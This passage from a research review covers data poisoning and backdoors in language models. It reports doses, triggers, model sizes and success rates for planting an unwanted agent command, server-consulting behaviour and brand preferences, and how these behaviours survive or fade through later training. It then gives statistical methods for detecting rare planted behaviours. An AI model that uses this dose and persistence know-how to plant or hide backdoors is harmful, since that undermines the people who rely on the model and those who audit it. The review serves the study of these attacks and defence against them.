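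The single-example guarantee is harder to apply to language models. An attacker can make the values in a numerical input as large as the proof requires, but text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and language models usually rescale their activations at every layer. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor at any model size tested.

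The theory also supports the finding that tests on clean inputs are poor at detecting a trigger. In Seddik and Seddik's model, the loss of clean accuracy grows with the square of π, so a tenth of the poison causes about a hundredth of the loss. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measure this kind of general damage in language models by the rise in perplexity on clean text. In their pretraining runs, the rise followed a power law in the poisoned fraction, with an exponent that varied with model size and training time. They didn't measure whether a planted behaviour appeared, so their law doesn't give an expression threshold.

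None of these theories covers an always-on preference. The closest case is Seddik and Seddik's linear model with α = 0, where the poison consists of mislabelled examples with no trigger. When S = 1.5, each percentage point of π raises the error rate on the source class by about 0.28 points, and the effect depends only on the poisoned fraction. But this poison pushes a whole class of inputs towards one label, whereas a preference for one printer brand affects a small part of what a language model writes. The strength of that preference also depends on how much clean text answers the same questions, which the two-class model doesn't represent.

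## A planted behaviour that appears only after later training, and rarely

These theories assume that testing comes right after a single round of training. In a language model, a behaviour planted in one round may not appear until a later one. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* followed a planted behaviour through every stage.

The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, and poisoned at most 0.1% of the tokens. They then trained each model on clean data to act as a command-line agent, which handles a user's requests by writing commands for a computer to run. This took three stages: supervised fine-tuning on roughly 150,000 examples, preference training with DPO on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks. The planted behaviour was to write a particular unwanted command when the trigger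 was present.

### Two expression rates for the same model

The team tested each model on about 1,000 new requests containing the trigger and sampled 32 answers to each. Pass@1 is the share of all answers that contain the unwanted command, and Pass@32 is the share of requests with at least one such answer. The team emphasises Pass@32 because an agent in use may encounter the trigger many times, and an attacker needs only one success.

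The table shows Pass@32 at the end of each stage, with Pass@1 in brackets, for models trained with 0.1% of tokens poisoned. Each figure is an average over three seeds. The ordinary trigger is a kind of file path that can occur naturally in a user's request. The rare trigger is a string of unusual symbols that doesn't occur in ordinary text.

| Trigger | Model size (parameters) | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
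|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 8.0% (0.3%) | 14.2% (0.7%) | 15.4% (0.8%) | 13.1% (0.7%) |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 2.9% (0.1%) | 55.9% (14.1%) | 56.0% (13.6%) | 51.9% (10.9%) |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 30.2% (3.8%) | 92.0% (48.7%) | 91.3% (48.3%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 0.4% (0.0%) | 3.1% (0.2%) | 3.9% (0.3%) | 2.1% (0.1%) |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 1.1% (0.0%) | 6.8% (0.8%) | 6.9% (0.8%) | 4.0% (0.4%) |
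| Rare | 4 billion | 0.4% (0.0%) | 13.1% (2.2%) | 13.8% (2.3%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |

These results come from the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. With the other kind, average Pass@32 at the end of training never exceeded 3.2%. Clean models never wrote the command, with or without the trigger.

We can't calculate Pass@32 from the share of answers that contain the command, or the reverse. In one of the 4-billion-parameter runs with the rare trigger, 3.96% of the final answers contained the command. If every request had the same 3.96% chance of producing it on each attempt, Pass@32 would be 1 − (1 − 0.0396)³², or 73%. The measured Pass@32 was 20.0%, so the model wrote the command for only a fifth of requests, and in about one in five of its answers to those.

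### Why a test of the base model would have missed it

In most runs, the models rarely wrote the command after pretraining but wrote it much more often after fine-tuning. Preference training then changed the rates little, and reinforcement learning lowered most of them slightly.

The researchers' explanation is that the base model, meaning the model straight after pretraining, hasn't yet learned the chat format of the test requests. Base models also scored about zero on ordinary command-writing tasks in that format. A model that can't write a usable command will rarely write the unwanted one, whatever it has learned about the trigger. The poisoning didn't show up on general benchmarks either, where the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

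Souly and colleagues avoided this problem by planting gibberish. For other behaviours, a low rate in a base model is informative only if the model can produce a harmless behaviour of the same kind under the same prompt.

The largest model's average of 30.2% comes from three seeds with very different results. Pass@32 after pretraining was 1.3% in one run, about 4% in another and 85.0% in the third. After fine-tuning, all three runs were between 83.8% and 97.7%. The seed seems to have affected how early the behaviour became visible much more than how strong it eventually was. Fine-tuning didn't always strengthen the behaviour, though. In the smallest model, every run with the ordinary trigger started at 3.0% or higher, but one fell to 0.2% after fine-tuning.

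A planted trait can also stay hidden in a model that already follows the chat format. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on documents about fictional characters with two traits each, such as a love of owls and a love of acacia trees. After this training, neither model named the acacia as its favourite tree. The team then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 answers that named the owl as their favourite animal, and the preference for acacias also appeared.

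Across three such characters, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers after fine-tuning on the first, but didn't appear in models that had the same fine-tuning without the documents. Fine-tuning on a liking for cats instead of owls left the liking for acacias at 0%. But in one of the models, system prompts with an instruction to love owls raised it to 56% without further fine-tuning. A researcher who asked only about trees after the first stage would have concluded that the documents had no effect.

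### When later training removes or amplifies the behaviour

Clean preference training had almost no effect on the unwanted command, but it can remove other planted behaviours. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 2% of the refusals in a fine-tuning set. Their models then complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger. Clean preference training brought that rate close to zero, both with DPO and with a separate reward model.

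Their preference data came from the same public Anthropic collection that the command-line experiment used. The most likely reason for the different outcomes is that the collection contains many harmful requests for which the safer answer is preferred. Training on it therefore directly discourages complying with such requests, but the collection has little to do with writing commands. The two experiments also planted their behaviours at different stages, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

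Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates the planted behaviour without eliminating it. Their evidence is that poisoning both the fine-tuning data and the preference data works better than poisoning either alone. But in those runs, poisoned preference training replaced clean preference training. When they put clean preference training (DPO) between the two poisoned stages, the second poisoned stage couldn't revive the behaviour, which fits removal better than deactivation.

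Reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks seems to leave a triggered behaviour intact. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted an unwanted action in a customer-service agent, then trained the agent on 200 clean tasks without the trigger. The agent's success rate on the tasks rose from 35% to 45%, while the rate of the unwanted action barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, so the training did not penalise the planted action.

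If the planted behaviour earns reward, clean reinforcement learning can amplify it. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to consult an outside server that gave correct answers. Before reinforcement learning, the models consulted it on at most 0.2% of prompts. Afterwards, they consulted it on 40% to 98% of prompts of the kinds used in training, and on 13% to 30% of prompts of new kinds. In one run, the rate stayed at exactly 0% for the first 144 steps.

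The fraction of poisoned data still mattered, as repeating the procedure on a model with a lower fraction produced no amplification. Even in the successful runs, the planted behaviour started at or near zero, so a test before reinforcement learning could hardly have distinguished the two fractions.

Lai and colleagues also planted a brand preference this way. When the server's answers recommended one brand of 3D printer, Qwen3-8B mentioned that brand in 68% of its answers to separate questions, up from 7%. The model kept the preference even when it didn't consult the server. An attempt with Claude Haiku 4.5 failed because the model refused to repeat the recommendation.

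Whether later training rewards or opposes a behaviour doesn't explain every case. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning can erase a trained behaviour while leaving the model's capability intact. Graf and colleagues' brand preferences also mostly faded this way, but Zhang and colleagues' did not.

### The effects of model size and trigger

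After the full training, Pass@32 for the ordinary trigger was 13.1% in the smallest command-line agent, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. All three trained on the same amount of text, whereas the larger models in the main 250-document comparison trained on more clean data, which could have offset their advantage. The sizes of the gaps are uncertain because the middle model's three runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

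The researchers suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. Larger models may also learn the association better during pretraining. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, because the base-model test doesn't measure how well each model had learned the association.

The effect of model size can level off. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen-2.5 on a dataset in which 200 examples (5%) were poisoned. The model with 3 billion parameters took the unwanted action in 47% of tasks, while those with 7, 14 and 32 billion took it in 99.7%.

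The type of trigger mattered even more than size. In the largest command-line agent, Pass@32 was 92.7% for the ordinary trigger and 10.5% for the rare one. This gap seems to contradict the idea that a trigger works best when clean data never contains it, though part of it may come from how well the unwanted command suited the request. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set up software, while the rare one appeared in unrelated tasks, from which the team had removed any that might call for a similar command.

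Boisvert and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing only the trigger. With 5% of examples poisoned, a web-browsing agent took the unwanted action 98.2% of the time when the trigger was meaningful text and 8.4% when it was a random string of the same length. Raising the poisoned fraction to 25% increased the rate for the random string to 59.0%. A trigger that is absent from clean data may therefore still need a large share of poisoned examples, because the model also has to learn to recognise it, and random strings seem harder to learn.

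### Very small doses

The researchers also trained the 4-billion-parameter agent at two lower doses, using only the rare trigger and one seed per dose. The table shows the results after the full training.

| Poisoned fraction of tokens | Poisoned documents | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

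At the two lower doses, neither model wrote the command on the same tasks without the trigger. One run at each dose is too few to tell whether the rate really rises between 0.01% and 0.0005%.

The drop in Pass@32 from 20.0% to 0.8% probably exaggerates the effect of cutting the dose to a tenth, because the run in the top row had the highest rate of the three seeds at the larger dose. The lowest rate was 3.8%, which is about 5 times the rate at the smaller dose, whereas 20.0% is 25 times that rate.

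At the lowest dose, Pass@1 was 0.07%, or about one answer in 1,400. Roughly 22 of the 32,000 sampled answers contained the command, and these were spread over 14 requests. A tester who sampled only one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would see no unwanted command about half the time.

Additional runs with smaller models show that a single run can establish little. Each model trained on about 25 tokens per parameter, with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger. Pass@32 after the full training was 0.6% with 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% with 1.7 billion and 0.8% with 4 billion. The 20.8% is higher than the result of any of the three 1.7-billion-parameter runs with ten times as many poisoned documents, although those runs also had 2.5 times as much text. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor the poisoned fraction explains this pattern, so chance differences between runs are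 the most likely cause.

With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote the command on none of the requests after training on 250 poisoned documents, and on 92.7% of them after training on about 500,000. The team tested no number in between, so the expression threshold for its most effective attack could lie anywhere in that 2,000-fold range.

### Whether complex behaviours need more poison

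Although 250 documents were enough to plant gibberish, none of the five runs that used 250 documents to plant the unwanted command succeeded, across the three model sizes. But the documents in the command-line experiment averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiment, so the models trained on about an eighth as much poisoned text. The command also had to persist through three rounds of later training, while Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish straight after pretraining.

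Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack is a fairer comparison. It had a lasting effect when 0.001% of tokens were poisoned in a dataset of the same size. With ten times that share poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the unwanted command on 0.8% of requests with the rare trigger. This suggests that planting the command takes more poisoned data than planting gibberish, although the two experiments used different models, triggers and measures.

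A model can learn a complex action from relatively little poisoned data. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data, their customer-service agent took the unwanted action in 0% of tasks after 40 poisoned examples, 1% after 80 and 97% after 100. Those examples had the same format as the agent's later tasks. Much of the extra poison needed in pretraining may therefore serve to make the behaviour carry over to a new format rather than to teach the action.

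Conditions on when a behaviour appears can also make it harder to learn. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that a conditional loyalty to a person took far more examples to install than a fixed trigger. Even the unwanted command was a fixed string that the model could memorise. It is still unknown whether pretraining poison can plant a behaviour that has to adapt to each situation, such as adding a different flaw to every program.

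## Measuring an effect close to the threshold

At the two lowest doses in the command-line experiment, the agent wrote the unwanted command on 0.8% and 1.4% of requests. Results near a threshold often look like this, with a handful of planted answers from one or two training runs. Knowing how to analyse experiments matters most when the effect is small, but Miller (2024) argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that research on testing language models has largely ignored what other sciences know about it.

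### What a zero can hide

If a model expresses a preference at a true rate p, the chance that n independent responses all fail to show it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing nothing:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

A model that expresses the planted preference in none of 50 responses could still have a true rate of nearly 6%, and one that expresses it in none of 1,000 could still have a rate of 0.3%.

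In the German experiment, Clarke and colleagues sampled 50 responses per run for each name. If a single run measured 0%, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. With 400 poisoned lists, three runs measured 0%, which lowers that limit to 2% if all 150 responses are independent but doesn't rule out a small effect.

Low rates of a behaviour are easiest to detect when a clean model never shows it, because one appearance is then evidence of poisoning. If a poisoned model shows the behaviour in 1% of its responses, sampling 161 responses gives an 80% chance of seeing it at least once.

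### Telling two rates apart

When the clean model sometimes gives the planted answer too, a researcher has to compare two rates. The number of independent responses needed from each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates. The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

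| Rate in clean model | Rate in poisoned model | Responses needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 10% | 11% | 14,700 |
| 50% | 51% | 39,200 |

A forced-choice test, in which a clean model picks each of two printer brands about half the time, can be more sensitive to a planted preference than a free-text test. This is because the effect of poison may be more consistent across the two tests when measured in odds than in percentage points. Doubling the odds moves a forced choice from 50% to 67%, which takes about 130 responses per model to detect. In free text, the same doubling moves a brand from 1% of responses to just under 2%, which takes about 2,400. If poison instead added one percentage point in both tests, the gain would be much harder to detect from the 50% baseline. A forced choice also doesn't measure how often the model would bring up the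 brand unprompted.

The two low-dose agents' rates of 0.8% and 1.4% correspond to 8 and 14 requests out of about 1,000 each. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about 20% of the time. These results therefore don't establish the order of the two doses, which *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also attributes to noise. Establishing it would take about 4,700 requests per model and more than one training run.

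The 1.4% also counts requests for which at least one of 32 attempts contained the command. If every request were equally likely to produce the command, the rate per answer, q, would satisfy 1 − (1 − q)³² = 0.014, which gives q = 0.044%. This is the lowest average rate that could produce the 1.4%. The measured rate of 0.07% is higher because some requests produced the command more than once.

### Fifty answers can be worth ten

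These calculations assume that responses are independent, but Clarke and colleagues' 50 answers were five to each of ten questions. If a model always answered some questions in German and never did so for the others, the repeats would add no information. Zero out of 50 would then be equivalent to zero out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate of 26%.

Answers to the same question are usually partly correlated. With m answers per question and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same question, the effective number of answers is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. At ρ = 0.5, five answers to each of ten questions are equivalent to about 17 independent answers, not 50.

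Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group of related questions to the usual formula. Clustering tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on a maths test with the same questions in several languages. On another reading test the increase was only 10%, so the size of the correction is hard to know without calculating it.

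Sampling each question more often helps only up to a point. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n,

where x is a question's true rate and σ² is the variance from sampling its answers. In Miller's example, the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Going from one answer per question to two then removes a third of the variance and going to four removes half, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds. The rest comes from the choice of questions.

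A researcher can also reduce the noise by asking both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. This halves the variance of the estimated difference if the models' question-level scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points then takes about 727 questions by Miller's sample-size formula, assuming scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no sampling noise. Miller's own example gives 969 because of an error in the variance. A poisoned model and its clean control share nearly all their training, so their scores may be much more strongly correlated. The same calculation gives about 145 questions at a correlation of 0.9.

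### One training run per dose

None of these methods reduces the variation between training runs. In one set of runs by Clarke and colleagues, three models trained with 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists gave German answers 30%, 0% and 0% of the time. Pooling their answers gives 15 German answers out of 150, or 10%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 15%. Counting each run as one observation gives a standard error of 10 points and an interval from zero to 53%. The wider interval is the relevant one for a threshold because it covers what another model trained at the same dose might do, while the narrower one describes only those three models.

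If runs at the same dose have a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 10-point difference between two doses takes about 16 runs at each dose, no matter how many answers the researcher collects. Few poisoning experiments include close to that many runs.

Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, report a dose-response curve that shows why this matters. They fine-tuned four models on ordinary instructions plus a few poisoned examples that paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic or stereotyping answers. An automatic classifier then scored the toxicity of the models' answers to new prompts in that dialect. The first four rows of the table come from a set of about 4,000 clean examples and the last three from a set of 15,000.

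| Poisoned examples | Fraction of examples | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| 40 | 1% | 8.0 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 10.8 |
| 200 | 5% | 23.8 | 35.1 | 2.5 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 0.33% | 1.0 | 16.6 | 0.9 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 0.66% | 4.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.31% | 66.1 | 2.4 | 24.1 | 20.0 |

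In the larger Llama model, toxicity was 16.58 at a poisoned fraction of 0.33% and 2.43 at 1.31%. The unpoisoned model scored 5.30, higher than four of the six poisoned ones. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the pattern may reflect interactions between model scale, context length and how the trigger generalises. But they report one score per poisoned fraction, without repeated runs or uncertainty intervals, so chance is at least as good an explanation. A few very toxic answers can also change an average a lot.

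The two rows with 200 poisoned examples can't show how adding clean data changes the poison's effect, because each cell comes from a single run. Adding clean data cut the toxicity of the larger Llama model from 35.1 to 2.4, which would suggest that the fraction of poisoned data matters, but raised it in the other three models, which would suggest that clean data strengthens the poison. The table also has no unpoisoned model trained on the set of 15,000, so the three scores from that set lack a matching baseline.

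Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, show how misleading a single training run can be. They studied how models learn ordinary skills, but they varied the proportion of one kind of training data, as a poisoning experiment would. They reset the last layers of a small Qwen model, then trained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 random starting points for each mixture. With 5% questions, most models scored close to zero because they couldn't follow the answer format. With 10%, the models split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 scored in about the same range as the better group.

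At the middle dose, few of the models score near the average over runs. Zhao and colleagues argue that the probability of a successful run can change smoothly even when a plot with one run per dose shows a sudden jump. In another of their tasks, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size while the average among successful runs kept rising. A dose-response curve could dip for the same reason if the runs at one dose happened to include more failures.

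If each run at a dose has a 50% chance of success, three runs will all have the same outcome a quarter of the time and look like a clear result. Three failures out of three are compatible with a success probability as high as 63%. The failures with 100 documents in pretraining are stronger evidence because they occurred at all four model sizes. Near a threshold, the share of runs that pass the chosen level is more informative than the average rate alone.

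### Correcting for the judge

Many experiments use a second model to decide whether an answer shows the planted behaviour. If that judge catches a share s of true cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then a true rate t produces an observed rate of st + f(1 − t). Solving for t gives

t = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

If a judge detects the preference in 4% of responses, with a false positive rate of 3% and a sensitivity of 90%, the true rate is 0.01/0.87, or about 1.1%, and nearly three quarters of the detections are false positives.

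Near the threshold, a small error in the false-positive rate can greatly change the corrected result. If the false-positive rate were 2% instead of 3%, the true rate would be 2.3%, and if it were 4%, the true rate would be zero. Measuring a 3% false-positive rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 hand-checked clean answers. Running the judge on a clean control as well is often easier, since equal false-positive rates cancel out in the difference between the two models.

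They may not be equal, because poison can change the style of answers without fully planting the behaviour. Clarke and colleagues checked 220 answers in which their judge had found a 19th-century persona. The main human rater confirmed a coherent persona in 55.5% of them. On a subsample of 40, that rater confirmed 47.5% and a stricter rater confirmed 27.5%. Much of the rest contained scattered archaic or historical details.

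Those fragments appeared only when the prompt contained the trigger name, so the poison had an effect, but its size is much less certain. The audited answers came from Gemma models trained on 5,000 examples. When the team varied the poisoned fraction in sets of that size, using names from the same book that are still in use as clean data, the judge's highest average rate was 47.8%. If the confirmed shares apply to that setting, the true rate was about 27% by the main rater's standard and 13% by the stricter rater's. The audit covered only answers the judge had marked positive, so it can't correct for cases the judge missed.

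Automatic classifiers can fail in the same selective way. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained one model with five trigger names, each tied to a different language. The model appeared to answer the fifth name in Swahili, but those answers were repetitive text that the language classifier had labelled as Swahili. Answers in the other four languages mostly passed a separate coherence check.

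Besides measuring toxicity, Abbas and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for racial stereotypes. It flagged them in 32% to 42% of Qwen's answers at every dose from 4 to 200 poisoned examples, with no clear trend. They take the high rates at low doses as a sign that little poison is needed, but they give no figure for the unpoisoned Qwen model. A judge with many false positives would produce the same flat pattern, and so would a bias that the model had before poisoning.

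### Baselines, wording and checkpoints

The result of a single clean training run depends partly on chance. Suppose a researcher trains one poisoned model and three clean ones with different seeds, and the poisoned model expresses the preference most often. Even if the poison had no effect, that would happen one time in four. The researcher would need 19 clean models to bring the chance down to 5%. Splitting the runs evenly achieves the same with six models in total, because three poisoned models would have the three highest rates by chance one time in 20. With four of each, the poisoned models would have the four highest rates by chance one time in 70.

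Repeating the same question can't show whether a preference depends on its wording. In their owl experiment, Clarke and colleagues asked only for a favourite animal in one word, 50 times per user name. More answers would have measured the response to that question more precisely, but a request to recommend an animal for a school project might have given a different result. To make a claim about preferences in general, a researcher needs many differently worded questions and should treat the answers to each wording as a group in the analysis.

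Reporting the checkpoint with the highest measured rate biases the result upward. Suppose a model's true rate is 2% at each of ten checkpoints, and a researcher samples 50 independent answers at each. The highest of the ten observed rates will be 5.4% on average. The bias is largest relative to the effect when the effect is small.

In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, the German rate averaged 72.0% at the end of training and 86.7% at each run's best checkpoint. In their owl experiment with 15,000 clean lists, the increase was 17.9 points at the end of training and 25.1 points when they took each rate at its best checkpoint. Some of the difference may be real change during training. A researcher can avoid the selection bias by always testing the last checkpoint, or by choosing a checkpoint with one set of answers and measuring the rate with another.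 Using the clean control's best checkpoint too makes the comparison fairer, but doesn't make either rate accurate.

### Jumps created by the measure

Suppose more poisoned data raises the probability that a model names Brand B over Brand A from 0.45 to 0.55. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the more likely answer, the expression rate rises from 0% to 100%.

The sampling temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. At temperature T, a choice with probability p out of two options becomes

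p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)].

At temperature 1, the expression rate rises from 45% to 55%. At temperature 0.2, it rises from 27% to 73%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the change approaches a complete flip from 0% to 100%. Researchers testing the same two models could therefore report a gentle slope, a steep slope or a sudden threshold, depending on the temperature they used.

Longer answers can create a similar effect without greedy decoding. If a planted string has 20 tokens and the model gets each one right with probability 80%, it writes the whole string about 1% of the time. At 90% per token the rate is 12%, and at 95% it is 36%. The per-token probability can therefore rise smoothly while the complete string seems to appear suddenly.

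Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), about skills that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. They found that replacing all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones removed many of the jumps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cites the contrast between jumps in accuracy and smooth changes in token probability as a challenge to claims of sudden abilities. All-or-nothing scoring could also explain part of the sudden shift to false answers in individual runs of continued pretraining.

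Later work has found jumps that this argument doesn't remove:

- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) all began to improve once pretraining loss fell below a certain level.
- *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to remaining jumps in tasks such as modular arithmetic. It also objects that one score for identifying jumps can miss an obvious case, such as four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%.
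- *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including vocabulary use.
- Zhao and colleagues found that their two groups of models remained separate when they measured continuous loss instead of accuracy.

A jump in the expression rate therefore isn't enough to show either a jump in what the model has learned or an artefact of measurement. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the choice of measure depends on what the score means for the task as well as on its mathematical form. With greedy decoding, a user gets a different recommendation when the probability passes 0.5, so the threshold is real for that user even though nothing special happened inside the model at that dose.

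When the answer is a single token, a researcher can record its probability instead of sampling. This removes the sampling noise, which in Miller's example cuts the variance by two thirds compared with one sampled answer per question. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute. When the questions' true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, greedy decoding rounds each rate to 0 or 1 and triples the variance between questions. It can also shift the average, which rises from 67% to 75% if the rates are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1.

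A model's probabilities and its written answers can disagree, so probabilities are most useful for finding small shifts that researchers can then check for in written answers.

### A secret with a known chance rate

In *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026), a planted behaviour was detectable at a very low dose because the researchers could calculate exactly how a clean model would perform. Their method was meant to let a dataset's owner check whether someone had trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and adds poisoned text that teaches the link between them without containing the secret.

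To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. The owner picked the response at random from a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, so if the model never trained on the data, each token has a 20/49,136 chance (about 0.04%) of being a hit, whatever else the model has learned. The number of hits then follows a binomial distribution, and the test needs neither a clean control nor a judge.

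With four secrets of one token each, the chance of four hits is 0.000407⁴, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Bouaziz and colleagues report a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong without the poison) of about 10⁻¹⁴ for a 360-million-parameter model. They poisoned 0.003% of its 5 billion training tokens, or about 150,000 tokens. With five tokens per secret, the p-value for a 1.4-billion-parameter model was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

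Even a weak effect can be conclusive when hits are very unlikely by chance. A model with 135 million parameters placed only 20% of the secret tokens in its top 20. With 20 secret tokens, that would be four hits, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ in a clean model. The team tested poisoned fractions from 0.0001% to 0.01% of tokens, and the method worked at 0.001% and above. Further training on a billion tokens of clean text didn't lower the scores.

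A tiny p-value shows that the poison had some effect, but the effect may be small. A token ranked 20th may have a very low probability, so the model could pass the detection threshold while rarely writing the secret. The test also requires knowing the secret, so an outside auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't use it.

A preference for one printer brand has no such calculable baseline, but an experimenter can create one by choosing targets at random. Suppose the experimenter takes 100 pairs of rival brands and tosses a coin to decide which brand in each pair the poison promotes. If the poison has no effect, the model will favour the promoted brand in about 50 pairs, regardless of which brands it favoured before. It would favour the promoted brand in 59 or more pairs less than 5% of the time. Comparing the model's preference in each pair with that of a control model trained on clean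 data would make the test more sensitive, because strong existing preferences can hide small shifts.

### Spacing the doses and fitting a curve

The doses in a grid should usually grow by a constant ratio, as in 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples. Equal steps waste runs at the high end, where 1,000 and 1,025 examples are practically the same dose. With a ratio of 2, the researcher can place the threshold within a factor of 2 anywhere on the grid.

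Testing in stages saves more runs. If an attack fails at one dose and succeeds at 2,000 times that dose, four further doses can narrow the gap to a factor of 1.6. Each is set at the midpoint of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. This works only if the rate rises steadily and every result is clear. One unlucky run can send the search into the wrong half, and a curve that rises and falls, as in the German experiment, can make it fail. A coarse grid across the whole range should come first, with repeated runs at each dose.

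Fitting a curve uses all the doses at once, so one odd result matters less. A common choice is the logistic curve,

ln[r / (1 − r)] = a + b ln d,

where r is the expression rate and d is the dose. For the ambiguous 70% threshold in the fine-grained test of a LoRA adapter, a logistic curve through the six averages quoted earlier gives about 20 examples, with a 95% interval of roughly 18 to 22. The calculation treats the six averages as equally reliable. With the individual runs, a researcher could also allow for the greater variation at some doses.

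For an always-on preference, the fitted curve should start at the clean model's rate instead of zero. A logistic curve would be wrong for a rate that falls at high doses. If the data contain only a clear failure and a clear success, as with 100 and 250 documents, the fit can't determine the slope, so the range between the two doses reflects the uncertainty better than a single fitted threshold does.

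Researchers should also decide on the questions, judge, temperature, checkpoint and expression level before seeing the results. If the poison has no effect and they try 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. They can still explore other measures, but should confirm anything they find with new training runs.

### Forecasting answers too rare to sample

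A behaviour too rare to appear in a test may still appear often in a product that handles millions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this risk from each test prompt's probability of producing the behaviour. That probability may be negligible for most prompts but much higher for a few.

Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for the riskiest prompts, it approximately follows

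−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. The formula then predicts that one prompt in 10,000 exceeds 4.6% and one in 100,000 exceeds 13%. A test with 1,000 prompts would contain neither of those last two kinds, except by luck.

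The team tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, forecasts for the single riskiest prompt were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

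Jones and colleagues' method could help where a planted behaviour is concentrated in a few prompts, as it was in the low-dose agents, although they didn't study poisoned models. A researcher would have to make the same forecast for a clean control, because rare unwanted answers also occur without poison. Forecasts from ten prompts are also sensitive to which prompts are in the test. The method assumes that future prompts resemble those in the test. If none of the test prompts contains the trigger, the forecast can be close to zero even for a model that shows the planted behaviour whenever the trigger appears.
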